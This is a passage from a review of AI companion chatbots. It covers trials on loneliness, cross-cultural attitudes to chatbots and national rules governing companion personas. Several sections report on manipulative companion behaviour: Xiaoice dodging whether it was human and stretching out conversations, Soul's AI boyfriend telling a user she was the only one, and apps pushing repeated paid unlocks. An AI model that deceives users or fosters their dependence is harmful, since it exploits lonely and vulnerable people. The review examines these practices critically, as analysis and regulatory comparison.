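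Longer trials with other comparisons have been less favourable. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, assigned 296 first-term university students to text a supportive chatbot called Sam, text a randomly chosen fellow student, or write a short journal entry every day for two weeks. The Star reports that loneliness fell by about 9 percent among those who texted another student and by about 2 percent among both those who texted Sam and those who kept a journal. The similar fall in the journal group suggests that the small improvement among Sam's users was not due to the chatbot itself.

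In UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Dunn, the study's senior author, said that new students are a hard test for a chatbot because they are surrounded by other people who also want to make friends. Dunn suggested that AI companions might do more for isolated people such as some older adults.

The largest trial took place in France. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, 2026) asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov puts the total at 12,365 people, with half in each group. The people who talked to AI enjoyed the conversations but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood.

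They also ate dinner alone more often and spent less time with friends and family. This is the best evidence that AI conversation can cause isolation as well as loneliness. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, which would leave people less inclined to go out or call someone.

The size of the trial makes these results hard to attribute to chance, but the effects could still be small. With around 6,000 people in each group, researchers can reliably detect a difference of about 0.05 SD, which is too small to notice in a friend. In Guingrich and Graziano's 21-day trial, half of the 183 participants talked to a companion for ten minutes a day while the others played word games. It found no significant effect on social health, but a trial of that size could easily miss an effect of 0.1 SD.

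A trial that blocked access to AI found an effect in the same direction as the French trial. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Software blocked their access to more than thirty AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness was 0.10 SD lower in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile. Two weeks after the trial, the difference was 0.16 SD, although only 442 people answered that survey.

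Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for work or information, and only 3 percent of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial is therefore weak evidence about companions, but it suggests another way AI could make people lonelier. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help when they didn't have AI. Someone who asks AI instead of a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet misses a short conversation. However, participants knew which group they were in, and people who have just given up AI may expect to feel more sociable.

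The French trial also differs from ordinary use because the researchers told people to have the conversations. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial in which people talked to ChatGPT every day about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. As its title indicates, AI support was better only for people who chose it, but the conversations changed people's preferences about whom to talk to even without that benefit. If choice matters in this way, the French trial may underestimate how much a companion helps people who seek one out, though it is a fair test of recommending AI conversation to the public as a cure for loneliness.

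Together, the trials suggest that a chatbot can relieve loneliness for an hour or a few days, but that a month of conversations does not reduce it for most people and may increase it slightly. They provide much less evidence about severely lonely people. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that it remains unknown whether chatbots help these people, and that these people may also be more vulnerable to harm.

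### Do the effects differ between countries?

The Korean evidence looks more favourable than the French. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) describes a South Korean study in which students talked to a social chatbot several times a week for four weeks. Their loneliness fell by an average of 15 percent and their social anxiety by 18 percent. This is probably the study of Scatter Lab's chatbot Luda that had no control group. The Canadian students who only kept a journal also became slightly less lonely, so some of the Korean improvement might have happened without the chatbot. People also tend to volunteer for such studies when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better a month later anyway.

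PsyPost reports that in another study, much longer than any of the trials above, people who used Replika were less lonely than a control group after one, three and five months. Teachers were also encouraged to communicate more with participants and attend to their psychological needs, so Replika may not account for the whole difference. The small Japanese trial of a talking robot for older women measured sleep, stress and memory, so its results don't show whether a phone app makes young adults less lonely.

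The Korean and French studies differ too much to show that companions help Koreans and harm the French. The Korean study had no control group and followed students who used a chatbot designed for friendship, while the French trial asked adults of all kinds to use whichever AI tool they liked. Any of these differences could explain the results. The six-country European study compared populations directly, but it compared how lonely users were, not how chatbots affected them. Folk and Dunn had participants in four countries, but only about 170 were Australian, and around 50 of those would have used chatbots socially at any one time.

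Researchers have therefore largely not compared the effects of companions in East Asia and the West, and it is unclear whether they differ. A proper comparison would run one trial in two countries, with the same chatbot, instructions and questions. If a month of daily conversations raised loneliness by 0.10 SD in France and had no effect in South Korea, detecting that difference reliably would take about 3,100 people in each of four groups, or around 12,500 altogether, slightly more than took part in the French trial.

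## Attitudes to machines as social partners

Two equally lonely people can differ in whether they would talk to a chatbot, because one may see it as a possible friend and the other as an embarrassing substitute for one. If seeing chatbots as possible friends is more common in East Asia than in the West, attitudes could explain differences in companion use that sex ratios, marriage and isolation do not.

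### Animism, religion and exposure

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feeling or understanding, to something that is not human. Animism is the view that everything is alive or has a soul. Someone who thanks a worn-out pair of shoes before throwing them away may believe the shoes have a spirit without believing they understood the thanks. In practice, anthropomorphism and animism are hard to separate. Ikari, Sato and colleagues measured both in Japan and the United States in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, and people's answers were so closely related that the researchers merged the two scales.

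*Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) argues that religious history makes East Asians more accepting of machines. Shinto and Buddhism allow for spirits in objects, so a robot can be part of the natural world. Christianity and Judaism set humans apart from everything else, so a machine that talks and thinks threatens that special status. Yam and colleagues believe these traditions still influence people who no longer follow them.

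Another proposed explanation for regional differences in attitude is exposure to robots, in fiction and in daily life. Japanese children grow up with Doraemon, a helpful robotic cat, while Hollywood gave Americans *The Terminator*. East Asia also has more robots. But exposure can also make people like machines less, because they find out how often machines fail. Exposure to AI doesn't divide neatly between East and West either. In early 2025 the Media Environment Research Institute found that about half of Tokyo residents had used generative AI, and it described the technology as part of everyday enjoyment in both Shanghai and Los Angeles.

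Yam and colleagues concede that most of their proposed mechanisms are untested.

### What people expect from a chatbot

The most direct test so far is *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots*, which Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine published in the Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology in 2025. PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* briefly summarizes it.

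Their first study compared 675 students at a Canadian university, 419 of East Asian and 256 of European descent. The students rated how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, a stranger and a chatbot. They then read an exchange of text messages and learned that one person in it had felt a strong emotional connection and could imagine a lasting friendship. All the students read the same messages, but some were told that the other party was a chatbot and others that it was a person.

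The table shows how far each group favoured humans over chatbots, in standard deviations.

| | East Asian descent | European descent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected enjoyment, friend over chatbot | 1.60 | 2.85 |
| Expected enjoyment, stranger over chatbot | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Approval of the bond, human over chatbot | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| Feeling unnerved, chatbot over human | 0.62 | 0.99 |

Both groups preferred humans on every measure, but the preference was weaker among students of East Asian descent. Those born outside Canada also expected to enjoy the chatbot slightly more than those born there.

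The second study surveyed 360 adults in the United States, 310 in Japan and 314 in China, each in their own language. Chinese participants expected to enjoy a chatbot less than a friend but more than a stranger, while Americans expected to enjoy the chatbot least. Japanese participants' ratings of the chatbot relative to human company fell between the two. Some of this contrast comes from attitudes to people, because the East Asian participants generally expected less enjoyment from friends and strangers than the Americans did.

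The results were weaker when people judged someone else's bond. Only one of the four planned comparisons came out as predicted, the one between Chinese and American approval. Chinese participants approved of a bond with a chatbot about as much as a bond with a human, whereas Americans approved of the chatbot bond less, by 0.60 standard deviations. Japanese participants did not differ from Americans in this respect. Folk, Wu and Heine also asked how unnerved people felt, but the extra discomfort about chatbots did not differ significantly between Americans and either East Asian group.

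The researchers also dropped anyone who misremembered whether the exchange involved a chatbot or a person. This removed 34 percent of the Chinese participants and 29 percent of the Japanese, but only 10 percent of the Americans. When these participants were included, the second study's significant group differences remained, but the first study's difference in approval was no longer significant. A larger limitation is that nobody in either study talked to a chatbot.

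### Does anthropomorphism explain the difference?

Folk, Wu and Heine used mediation analysis, which divides a difference between two groups into a part that runs through some third variable and a part that doesn't. In outline:

anthropomorphism = a · group

expected enjoyment = c · group + b · anthropomorphism

total difference in enjoyment = c + a · b

Group is 1 for East Asians and 0 for Westerners. The term a is how much more East Asians anthropomorphize than Westerners, and b is how much expected enjoyment rises with anthropomorphism among people in the same group. The product ab is the part of the group difference in expected enjoyment that anthropomorphism could account for, and c is the rest.

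In the second study, Chinese and Japanese participants anthropomorphized technology more than Americans did, and this tendency statistically accounted for part of the difference in attitudes between each group and the Americans. It still did so after the researchers allowed for people's exposure to advanced technology, which they measured with one question.

The first study gives much less support for anthropomorphism as the explanation. General anthropomorphism did not significantly mediate the difference between the two groups of students. A single question about whether the average robot has consciousness did, but the researchers chose that question afterwards. The indirect effect through this belief was 0.06 and the direct effect was 0.49, so the belief accounted for about 11 percent of the difference. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the differences in both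 studies came primarily from anthropomorphism.

A significant a · b also doesn't establish a cause. The result could be the same if liking chatbots led people to see minds in them, or if something else raised both. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites earlier work in which lonely people were more likely to anthropomorphize, and they may also look forward to a chatbot's company for reasons other than seeing a mind in it.

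In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to chatbots designed to seem more or less human. The most humanlike version had a name, varied its response times, wrote informally and showed warmth. People rated it 0.39 points more humanlike than the plainest version on a five-point scale, but they did not trust it more in every country. Making people anthropomorphize a chatbot therefore doesn't reliably improve their attitude to it. However, the conversations avoided sensitive subjects, and a person can want a chatbot's company without trusting it.

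Schimmelpfennig and colleagues stress differences between cultures. The humanlike version seemed significantly more human in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. With 400 people per country, though, an effect of the same size everywhere would be expected to reach significance in only about four of the six countries, so reaching it in three is very weak evidence that Japanese people respond differently.

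### Robot studies and the trouble with "East Asian"

Studies comparing attitudes to robots in East Asia and the West have had mixed results. According to Yam and colleagues, a 2010 study found that Germans liked and trusted social robots less than Chinese and Korean people did, but a 2007 study led by Christoph Bartneck found more negative attitudes in the East. In 2009 Karl MacDorman's team reported that Japanese and American participants both preferred humans to robots and associated robots with weapons. A 2014 comparison found Japanese people and Europeans about equally afraid of robots. The Japanese had seen more robots on television and in comics but had met fewer in person.

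Many of these studies were small. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* notes that most studies of Japanese people found negative attitudes on only one part of a standard questionnaire, and a different part each time. Chance would produce much the same pattern.

Ikari and colleagues asked a far larger sample, 1,979 people in Japan and 1,802 in the United States, how acceptable it was to mistreat a robot, for instance by shooting at it with a pellet gun. Japanese participants objected more, by about half a standard deviation. But the two countries did not differ in animism, anthropomorphism or exposure to robots, which are supposed to explain Japanese openness.

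This result conflicts with that of Folk, Wu and Heine, who found that Japanese people scored higher than Americans on both animism and general anthropomorphism. Ikari's team had nearly six times as many Japanese and American participants, so their result deserves more weight. However, they left out questions about divinity in nature because these were too close to Shinto, and so may have understated Japanese animism. Their Japanese and American participants did differ in anthropocentrism, the belief that humans are the centre of the world, which was stronger among Americans. The religious explanation may therefore be more accurate for the West than for Japan.

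The Shinto explanation also fits poorly with evidence from other countries. Before their experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to a version of ChatGPT's model for about four minutes. Average ratings of how human it seemed were 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. All the countries in the higher group except India are mostly Christian or Muslim, so Shinto can't explain their ratings. When participants explained their ratings, 32 percent mentioned the flow of the conversation, while fewer than one in 200 mentioned a soul.

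The study had only 100 people each from Japan and South Korea, so it could have missed a modest difference between either country and the United States. It also left out China, where the evidence for a distinctive attitude is stronger. *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* found that Chinese participants anthropomorphized a service robot more than Americans did. *Imagining Others' Minds* cites a study that found higher scores in China too, but also in India.

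### Britain disapproves and Japan is pessimistic

In June 2026, YouGov published a poll of 9,912 people commissioned by the Tokyo media company Star X Gen. The table gives the share of respondents in each place who thought AI companions would improve connection and sexual wellness, according to an AFP story on GMA Network's website.

| | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Indonesia | 50% |
| Hong Kong | 34% |
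| Japan | 24% |
| United States | 20% |
| Germany | 15% |
| Britain | 9% |

Survey respondents were judging "AI intimacy companions", a category that ranged from chatbots to sex dolls, so someone happy to confide in ChatGPT could still have said no. The Daily Tribune's *Survey finds generational split over AI companions* replaced "sexual wellness" with "wellbeing", which makes the question sound like it was about friendship.

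The order of the countries fits YouGov's description of a profound split between Asian and Western markets, but Japan was only 4 points above the United States and 26 below Indonesia. Age probably explains some of the gap between Japan and Indonesia. Young adults were about twice as likely as people over 55 to expect emotional benefits from AI companions, and Indonesia has a much younger population than Japan. Japan's population is also older than that of the United States, so the gap between Japanese and Americans of the same age may be wider than 4 points.

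Use in Britain is hard to predict from attitudes, because the country had the lowest approval here but the highest use in the seven-country survey of emotional support. That survey's British sample included too many young people, but the adjusted estimate of use was still 38 percent. If that estimate is right, at least three-quarters of British users do not expect AI companions to improve connection and sexual wellness.

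People who ask a chatbot how to cope with stress but are uncomfortable with AI companions are not necessarily hypocrites, because seeking advice is very different from wanting a romantic partner. In YouGov's *Younger consumers show more awareness of AI companions but comfort remains low*, only 2 percent of Britons were interested in a romantic AI partner. People also use things that worry them. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite concerns about privacy and trust.

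A relationship with a chatbot may also look worse to outsiders than to the person in it. In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) showed conversations between simulated users and chatbots to 3,646 people in Britain, the United States, India and Nigeria. Readers liked and trusted the chatbots less when they behaved like companions, for example by validating the user's feelings or claiming a personal bond. However, the readers weren't receiving the sympathy themselves, a limitation shared by Folk, Wu and Heine's questions about another person's chatbot friendship.

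Japanese people don't seem especially fond of machines. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* (March 2026) draws on an Ipsos survey of more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries. Japanese respondents were about as pessimistic about AI as people in several Western countries, and far more pessimistic than people elsewhere in Asia.

The article suggests that general pessimism about AI in Japan comes from gloom about the economy, distrust of the government and companies that promote AI, and little experience of using it. About 19 percent of Japanese employees used AI at work, compared with 30 to 55 percent in other countries with comparable data. None of these reasons has much to do with companionship, and someone who fears that AI will take their job may still enjoy talking to it. Experience is also changing quickly among the young, since Gault reports more daily use of AI by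 young people in Japan than in the United States. General pessimism is therefore weak evidence about Japanese attitudes to AI companions, but it is a good reason not to infer those attitudes from Shinto or Doraemon.

### Attitudes or supply?

If Koreans spend more time with AI characters, the whole reason could be that they have a better and cheaper product. A Korean teenager can talk to characters on Zeta for free, in fluent Korean, in stories that follow the conventions of Korean web fiction. An American who wants a romantic partner on Replika has to subscribe.

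The supply of AI companions can change how much people use them without any change in attitudes. Zeta spread in Japan faster than national attitudes change. Chinese companies also closed companion services in the summer of 2026 while their users still wanted them.

Language and genre probably matter too. Folk, Wu and Heine chose imagined conversations partly because a chatbot might speak Japanese less well than English, and because ChatGPT isn't available in China. Ordinary users face the same differences. Chinese companies could build on romance games that already had millions of female players. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the Chinese platforms Xiaohongshu and Douyin favour AI-made content and often show it in place of human work. People who watch AI-made dramas every day may find an AI character less strange.

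But companies also launch romance apps where they expect customers, so a large supply of them may itself result from favourable attitudes. Looking at general assistants partly avoids this problem, because they are widely available regardless of demand for companions. In the S&P survey, about a quarter of AI users in each of China, India and South Korea used AI for companionship. Yet Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that Indians were among the people who saw the chatbot as most human, and South Koreans among those who saw it as least human. If anthropomorphism strongly drove companion use, Indians should have used AI for companionship much more than South Koreans did.

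The Canadian students provide the best evidence that attitudes differ for reasons other than supply. They attended the same university and could download much the same apps, yet those of East Asian descent were more open to chatbots. But some of them had grown up in Asia, where the apps and television available may have shaped their views. The study also measured only what students expected to enjoy, so it can't show whether these students used companions more than their classmates did.

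## The relationship norms that laws and companies now impose

Until recently, the companies that made AI companions decided almost everything about how they behaved. Microsoft let Xiaoice avoid saying whether it was human, and the company behind Soul gave its AI boyfriend a bossy manner and a shop for virtual gifts. Since late 2025, several governments have imposed norms for companions' personas. China has gone furthest, and as its rules came in, three of its largest technology companies closed the companion features on their assistants.

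### Which laws apply

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026) came into force on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with four other agencies. Under article 2, they cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication and provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt if they involve no such interaction.

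The regulator's December 2025 draft covered any emotional interaction with a humanlike AI. Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that much would depend on whether this meant only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final version is narrower, because the interaction must be continuing, but it doesn't settle whether general assistants are covered. A woman who tells Doubao about her marriage every night has a continuing emotional interaction with it, even if she has never given it a name. Assistants probably account for most companion use in China, so the reach of the rules depends heavily on how regulators read this article.

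Two American states have laws written for AI companions. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship, while California's covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs, so ChatGPT fits California's definition more easily.

The European Union and South Korea regulate companions through general AI laws. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and South Korea's AI Basic Act has had a similar rule since January 2026. Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, sets out principles and has no penalties. It contains none of the norms compared here, so the table leaves Japan out. A dash means the AI or companion law has no specific rule, though other laws, such as those on obscenity, may still apply.

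| Behaviour | China | California | New York | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that it is an AI | Always | If users could be misled; always for known minors | At the start and every three hours | Unless obvious | In advance |
| Romance with adults | Allowed, without obscene content | – | – | – | – |
| Romance with minors | Banned | Limits on sexual content only | – | – | – |
| Posing as a relative | Banned for minors | – | – | – | – |
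| Reminders to stop | Every two hours, to watch the time | Every three hours for known minors | – | – | – |
| Response to dependence | Warn the user | – | – | – | – |
| Response to a crisis | Intervene and call a contact | Refer to crisis services | Refer to crisis services | – | – |
| Pressure not to leave | Banned | – | – | Only if seriously harmful manipulation | – |
| Notice before a service ends | Required, no minimum period | – | – | – | – |

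More rules may follow in Europe. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions. Some members also want the AI Act to class companions as high-risk, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Han Kun Law Offices, 2026). American courts may also create norms. In a Florida case Han Kun describes, a federal judge refused to dismiss a claim that treated Character.AI as a defective product.

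### Saying that it is an AI

Every law in the table requires some form of disclosure. Article 18 of China's Measures requires providers to take effective steps to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. California requires disclosure to adults only if a reasonable person could otherwise be misled, so an app that advertises an "AI girlfriend" may not need to disclose anything more. New York requires a notice at the start of an interaction, which need not be repeated more than once a day, and further notices at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

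A company can satisfy such a rule in a way that few users notice. Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026) describes how a reporter tested dozens of characters on Chinese companion apps as the Measures came into force. The only label was a line of small greyish text that almost disappeared into the character's picture. The December draft would have required a pop-up at a user's first use of a service and at each later login, but the final version requires one only for users who seem dependent.

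Anthropic's constitution, a document published in January 2026 on how its Claude models should behave, takes a different approach to disclosure. Claude may play a human character if a user sets up the story, but it must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. This suits interactive fiction because a character can stay in role until the user asks in earnest, but the model has to judge whether the user is still playing. Character.AI avoids that problem by displaying a notice in each chat that the character is not a real person.

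Han Kun argues that people are much less likely to become emotionally dependent once they know they are talking to a machine. The firm offers no evidence for this, and the women who grew attached to Soul's AI boyfriend knew it was an AI. Preventing deception is reason enough to require disclosure, but disclosure may do little to prevent attachment.

### Romance

None of these laws forbids adults from having a romance with an AI. Article 8 of the Measures bans obscene content but does not ban romance, although news that Chinese users had lost their AI boyfriends could easily suggest otherwise.

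The same article does limit how a romantic persona may behave. It covers excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging their real relationships, but it's unclear whether a provider must do all three to break the rule. The English summary in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) joins them with "or", whereas Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) joins them with "and". If "or" is correct, a companion that flatters its user too much already breaks the rule. If "and" is correct, a regulator would also have to show that the user became dependent or addicted and that the user's other relationships suffered.

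The draft also banned false promises that seriously affect users' behaviour. That rule might have applied to Soul's AI boyfriend, which told Lai she was the only one, if a user had changed her life because of such a lie. The final version omits this rule but still bans using emotional manipulation to push people into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests.

One possible test of that ban is how companion apps prompt users to pay. On Xingye, the Beijing Daily reporter had exchanged about ten messages with a new character when a pop-up announced a new file that might be about the user. Opening it cost 400 "diamonds", or about 4 yuan (roughly 60 US cents). A record of a declaration of love cost 200 diamonds. Each purchase is small, but the app offers them repeatedly.

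The laws differ sharply on minors. Article 14 of the Measures bans virtual partners for everyone under 18 and requires a guardian's consent before a child under 14 uses any other companion service. The draft would have allowed emotional companions for minors with a guardian's consent, but the final version removed that option. In California, a 15-year-old can legally have a non-sexual AI boyfriend, but companies must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and to prevent a chatbot from telling a known minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

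American companies have adopted stricter rules than California's. Replika and Anthropic's Claude app are only for adults. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that rule out immersive romantic roleplay, even when it isn't explicit. Character.AI had already barred minors from open-ended chat, while Scatter Lab only keeps them out of Zeta's adult mode.

All of these rules depend on knowing who is a minor. Beijing Daily also tested age checks in *“AI陪伴”新规落地* (2026). The apps EVE and MoMood required proof of identity, but Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao let new users start without it. When the reporter told a character on Maoxiang that he was 13, a warning appeared, but he could close it and continue.

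Teenagers who did identify themselves as minors lost characters they had talked to for a long time. Zhumengdao limited these users to 40 minutes a day, and Xingye shut them out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. As long as age checks are this uneven, the ban mostly affects teenagers who are honest about their age and gives the others a reason to borrow a parent's identity card.

### Relatives and older users

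The draft and the final Measures differ most on older people. Article 13 of the draft barred providers from simulating an older user's relatives or anyone else with a particular relationship to the user. The final version omits this ban, and its Article 15 instead requires providers to guide older people in healthy use, display risks prominently and respond promptly to requests for help. Article 6 encourages companies to expand companionship services for older people.

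Under the draft, a 40-year-old man could have talked to an AI version of his late father, but his elderly mother could not have talked to an AI version of her late husband. The rule might also have excluded a doll like South Korea's Hyodol, which speaks like a grandchild, though the rule may have covered only imitations of real people.

The draft rule may have been aimed at fraud, since a swindler could use a grandson's voice to ask for money, and the same article dealt with threats to older users' property. Dropping the rule makes sense if the government wants companions to help with elderly care. But without it, an older person with dementia, who might believe a virtual grandchild is real, has less protection than a healthy 17-year-old, for whom article 14 bans virtual relatives as well as partners.

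Relatives and lovers are not always easy to tell apart in these apps. Beijing Daily found many characters listed under "romance" that were presented as an older brother, a guardian or a family member. Some had hundreds of thousands of conversations. No other law in the table regulates virtual relatives.

### Reminders to stop

Article 18 of China's rules gives providers two separate duties. They must remind every user to watch the time after each two hours of continuous use. If they find that a user is becoming too dependent, they must also remind that user, by a pop-up or something equally noticeable, that an AI is producing the conversation. Some accounts, including Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* and Latham & Watkins's, describe the two-hour reminder as applying only to users who show signs of dependence.

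Beijing Daily's account of the Chinese wording and Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) both list the same two duties separately. The draft separated them even more clearly, because it gave the two-hour rule its own article. It was also stricter, since it required the pop-up to tell users to pause.

The final rule will miss many heavy users because it counts only continuous use. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a student named Li who talked to a character on Doubao for more than five hours a day, partly while walking home or to a café. Someone who spreads five hours over three 100-minute sittings would never see a reminder. The Measures also don't specify how long a break resets the count.

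California requires a reminder every three hours, only for users known to be minors, and it must suggest a break. Character.AI's notice is stricter than either law because it appears after an hour by default. Scatter Lab has promised a daily cap for teenagers, which would add up their time across sessions and stop them at the limit instead of only reminding them.

### Dependence and crisis

Article 10 of the Measures forbids companies from offering services whose goal is to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. Companies must also be able to warn users about excessive dependence and guide them on emotional boundaries. Xiaoice's designers openly measured success by the length of conversations. A company that did so today would not necessarily break the rule, but it would find it harder to explain why it wanted longer conversations.

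The required response to dependence is weak by comparison. The company has to tell the user that the companion is an AI, which a dependent user almost certainly knows already. The Measures also don't define dependence, so companies have to decide whether, for example, five hours of use a day counts.

California and New York have no rule on dependence. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. That would be hard to prove about a companion that is merely very attentive.

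The companies that make general assistants have tried to describe better responses to users' reliance. Anthropic's constitution allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Zeta's training, by contrast, follows what users prefer when they choose.

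In October 2025, OpenAI added a section against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. A year later, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), the company reorganised the document around five values, including care and human agency, and removed much of its detailed guidance on style. The model now has to rely more on its own judgement. This could suit companionship, because the same sentence may comfort one person and encourage another to stay at home, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the model follows the rules.

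The rules for emergencies are more specific. Under article 13 of China's Measures, if a user shows extreme emotions, the companion must offer calming words and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows signs of suicide or self-harm, or is facing a major financial loss, the company must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. To make this possible, article 12 requires companies to collect these contacts when users register. The draft had required them only from minors and older people.

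The draft also required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly raised suicide. The final version dropped this requirement, possibly in part because of the number of cases. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, an app with a million weekly users would have about 1,500 such users every week and would need trained staff at all hours to take over their conversations.

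California and New York require companies to have a procedure for when users mention suicide and to refer them to crisis services. They don't require companies to call anyone. A call to a relative could save some users' lives, but others confide in a machine because of that relative, and they might not mention suicide if they knew the app might call.

### Leaving a conversation and losing a companion

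Article 19 of the Measures requires services to make it easy to leave. When a user asks to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep them there. This rule probably would not have stopped Xiaoice from offering a song to the man who said he was going to bed, because he did not ask the program to stop and companies can decide which keywords count.

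An early version of California's SB 243 included a related rule that would have restricted rewards given at unpredictable intervals to keep people engaged, but legislators removed the rule.

When a company closes a whole service, article 20 requires it to tell users beforehand, or to publish a notice promptly if it can't, but sets no minimum notice period. Article 16 lets users copy their chat records as well as delete them, whereas the draft mentioned only deletion. This is an improvement for anyone who wants to rebuild a companion elsewhere, although the records don't include the model that produced the character's replies.

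The Measures don't clearly cover changes to a companion's personality, which can be as upsetting as a closure, as Replika's users found in 2023. *告别“赛博恋人”？* (Cheng, 2026) cites a complaint from a self-described minor who had paid to unlock a companion. The app then kept requiring changes to the companion's persona and restricted romantic characters, without notice. Article 20 would probably not have helped, since the service continued.

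In the EU, general consumer law goes further than the companion laws. A company that supplies an ongoing digital service must normally give customers reasonable notice of a change that makes the service significantly worse, and customers may then end the contract.

### The closures of July 2026

Tencent removed the companion feature from its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June 2026. ByteDance and Alibaba did the same to Doubao and Qwen on 15 July, the day the Measures took effect. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026), the companies removed characters that users could customise, including some for language practice and writing, but kept the agents that shop or make bookings.

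Users had little time to prepare. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that Doubao gave 12 days' notice. Qwen announced on 4 July that it would shut down its humanlike agents on 10 July and the rest by 15 July. Both companies gave notice before the Measures took effect, so the new duty to warn users did not yet apply to them.

The law did not require these closures. Adult romance remained legal, and ByteDance kept offering it on Maoxiang and directed Doubao's users there. The company told them only that it was adjusting Doubao's functions, though Stanciuc notes that Chinese state media confirmed that the closures were connected to the rules. People in the industry told Cheng that the large companies were isolating a risk rather than giving up the business.

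The penalties make that explanation plausible. The highest fine under article 30 is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, which is trivial for ByteDance. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker 5 million euros, more than 150 times as much. But Chinese regulators can order a service to stop, and article 25 obliges app stores to act against apps that break the rules. By moving companions out of Doubao and into a separate app, ByteDance limits that risk to the new app instead of the whole assistant.

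The closures affected many characters. Sixth Tone reports that Doubao already had more than 8 million characters in May 2024, when it had only 26 million monthly users. ByteDance gave people until 15 October to move theirs to Maoxiang before it deleted them. Because the two apps' servers aren't connected, users doubted that their characters would be the same after the move.

Li, the student who talked to her companion for five hours a day, based him on Scaramouche, a character from the video game *Genshin Impact*. She credited him with pulling her out of self-doubt. Another user, Chen, modelled her companion on a former boyfriend, using recordings of his voice, and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She became addicted to it, and it made her cling to the past. When Doubao closed the feature, she moved her data to Maoxiang and paid another company for a new version, but neither felt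 the same. She would gladly pay to have the original back.

Chen seems to be the sort of user the Measures were meant to protect, but after the closure she went looking for a replacement. Others did the same, and Beijing Daily found rival apps advertising to them and users discussing how to get around the new apps' restrictions. Fu reports that some people uninstalled the old apps in protest or urged others to call the authorities. A doctoral student who researches AI companionship at Fudan University told Sixth Tone that companies should give users ways to mourn, save their memories and move their characters.

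Many Chinese people suspect that the government also wanted to raise the birth rate. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told Fu that any app that keeps women too absorbed to have children gets banned. But the Measures don't mention births, and the regulator's stated reasons, as Cheng reports them, include harm to minors and threats to people's lives and health. Experts Fu interviewed pointed to suicides among young Americans who had used companions. If the government had wanted to stop AI romance to raise the birth rate, it would also have had little reason to leave it legal for adults. Still, the ban on damaging users' real relationships is consistent with that motive, so the text alone can't rule it out.

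### Where the norms agree and where they conflict

Laws and companies agree most clearly that people should be able to find out they are talking to an AI. China and the two American states also forbid companions to ignore a suicidal user. China, California and most of the companies treat minors more strictly than adults.

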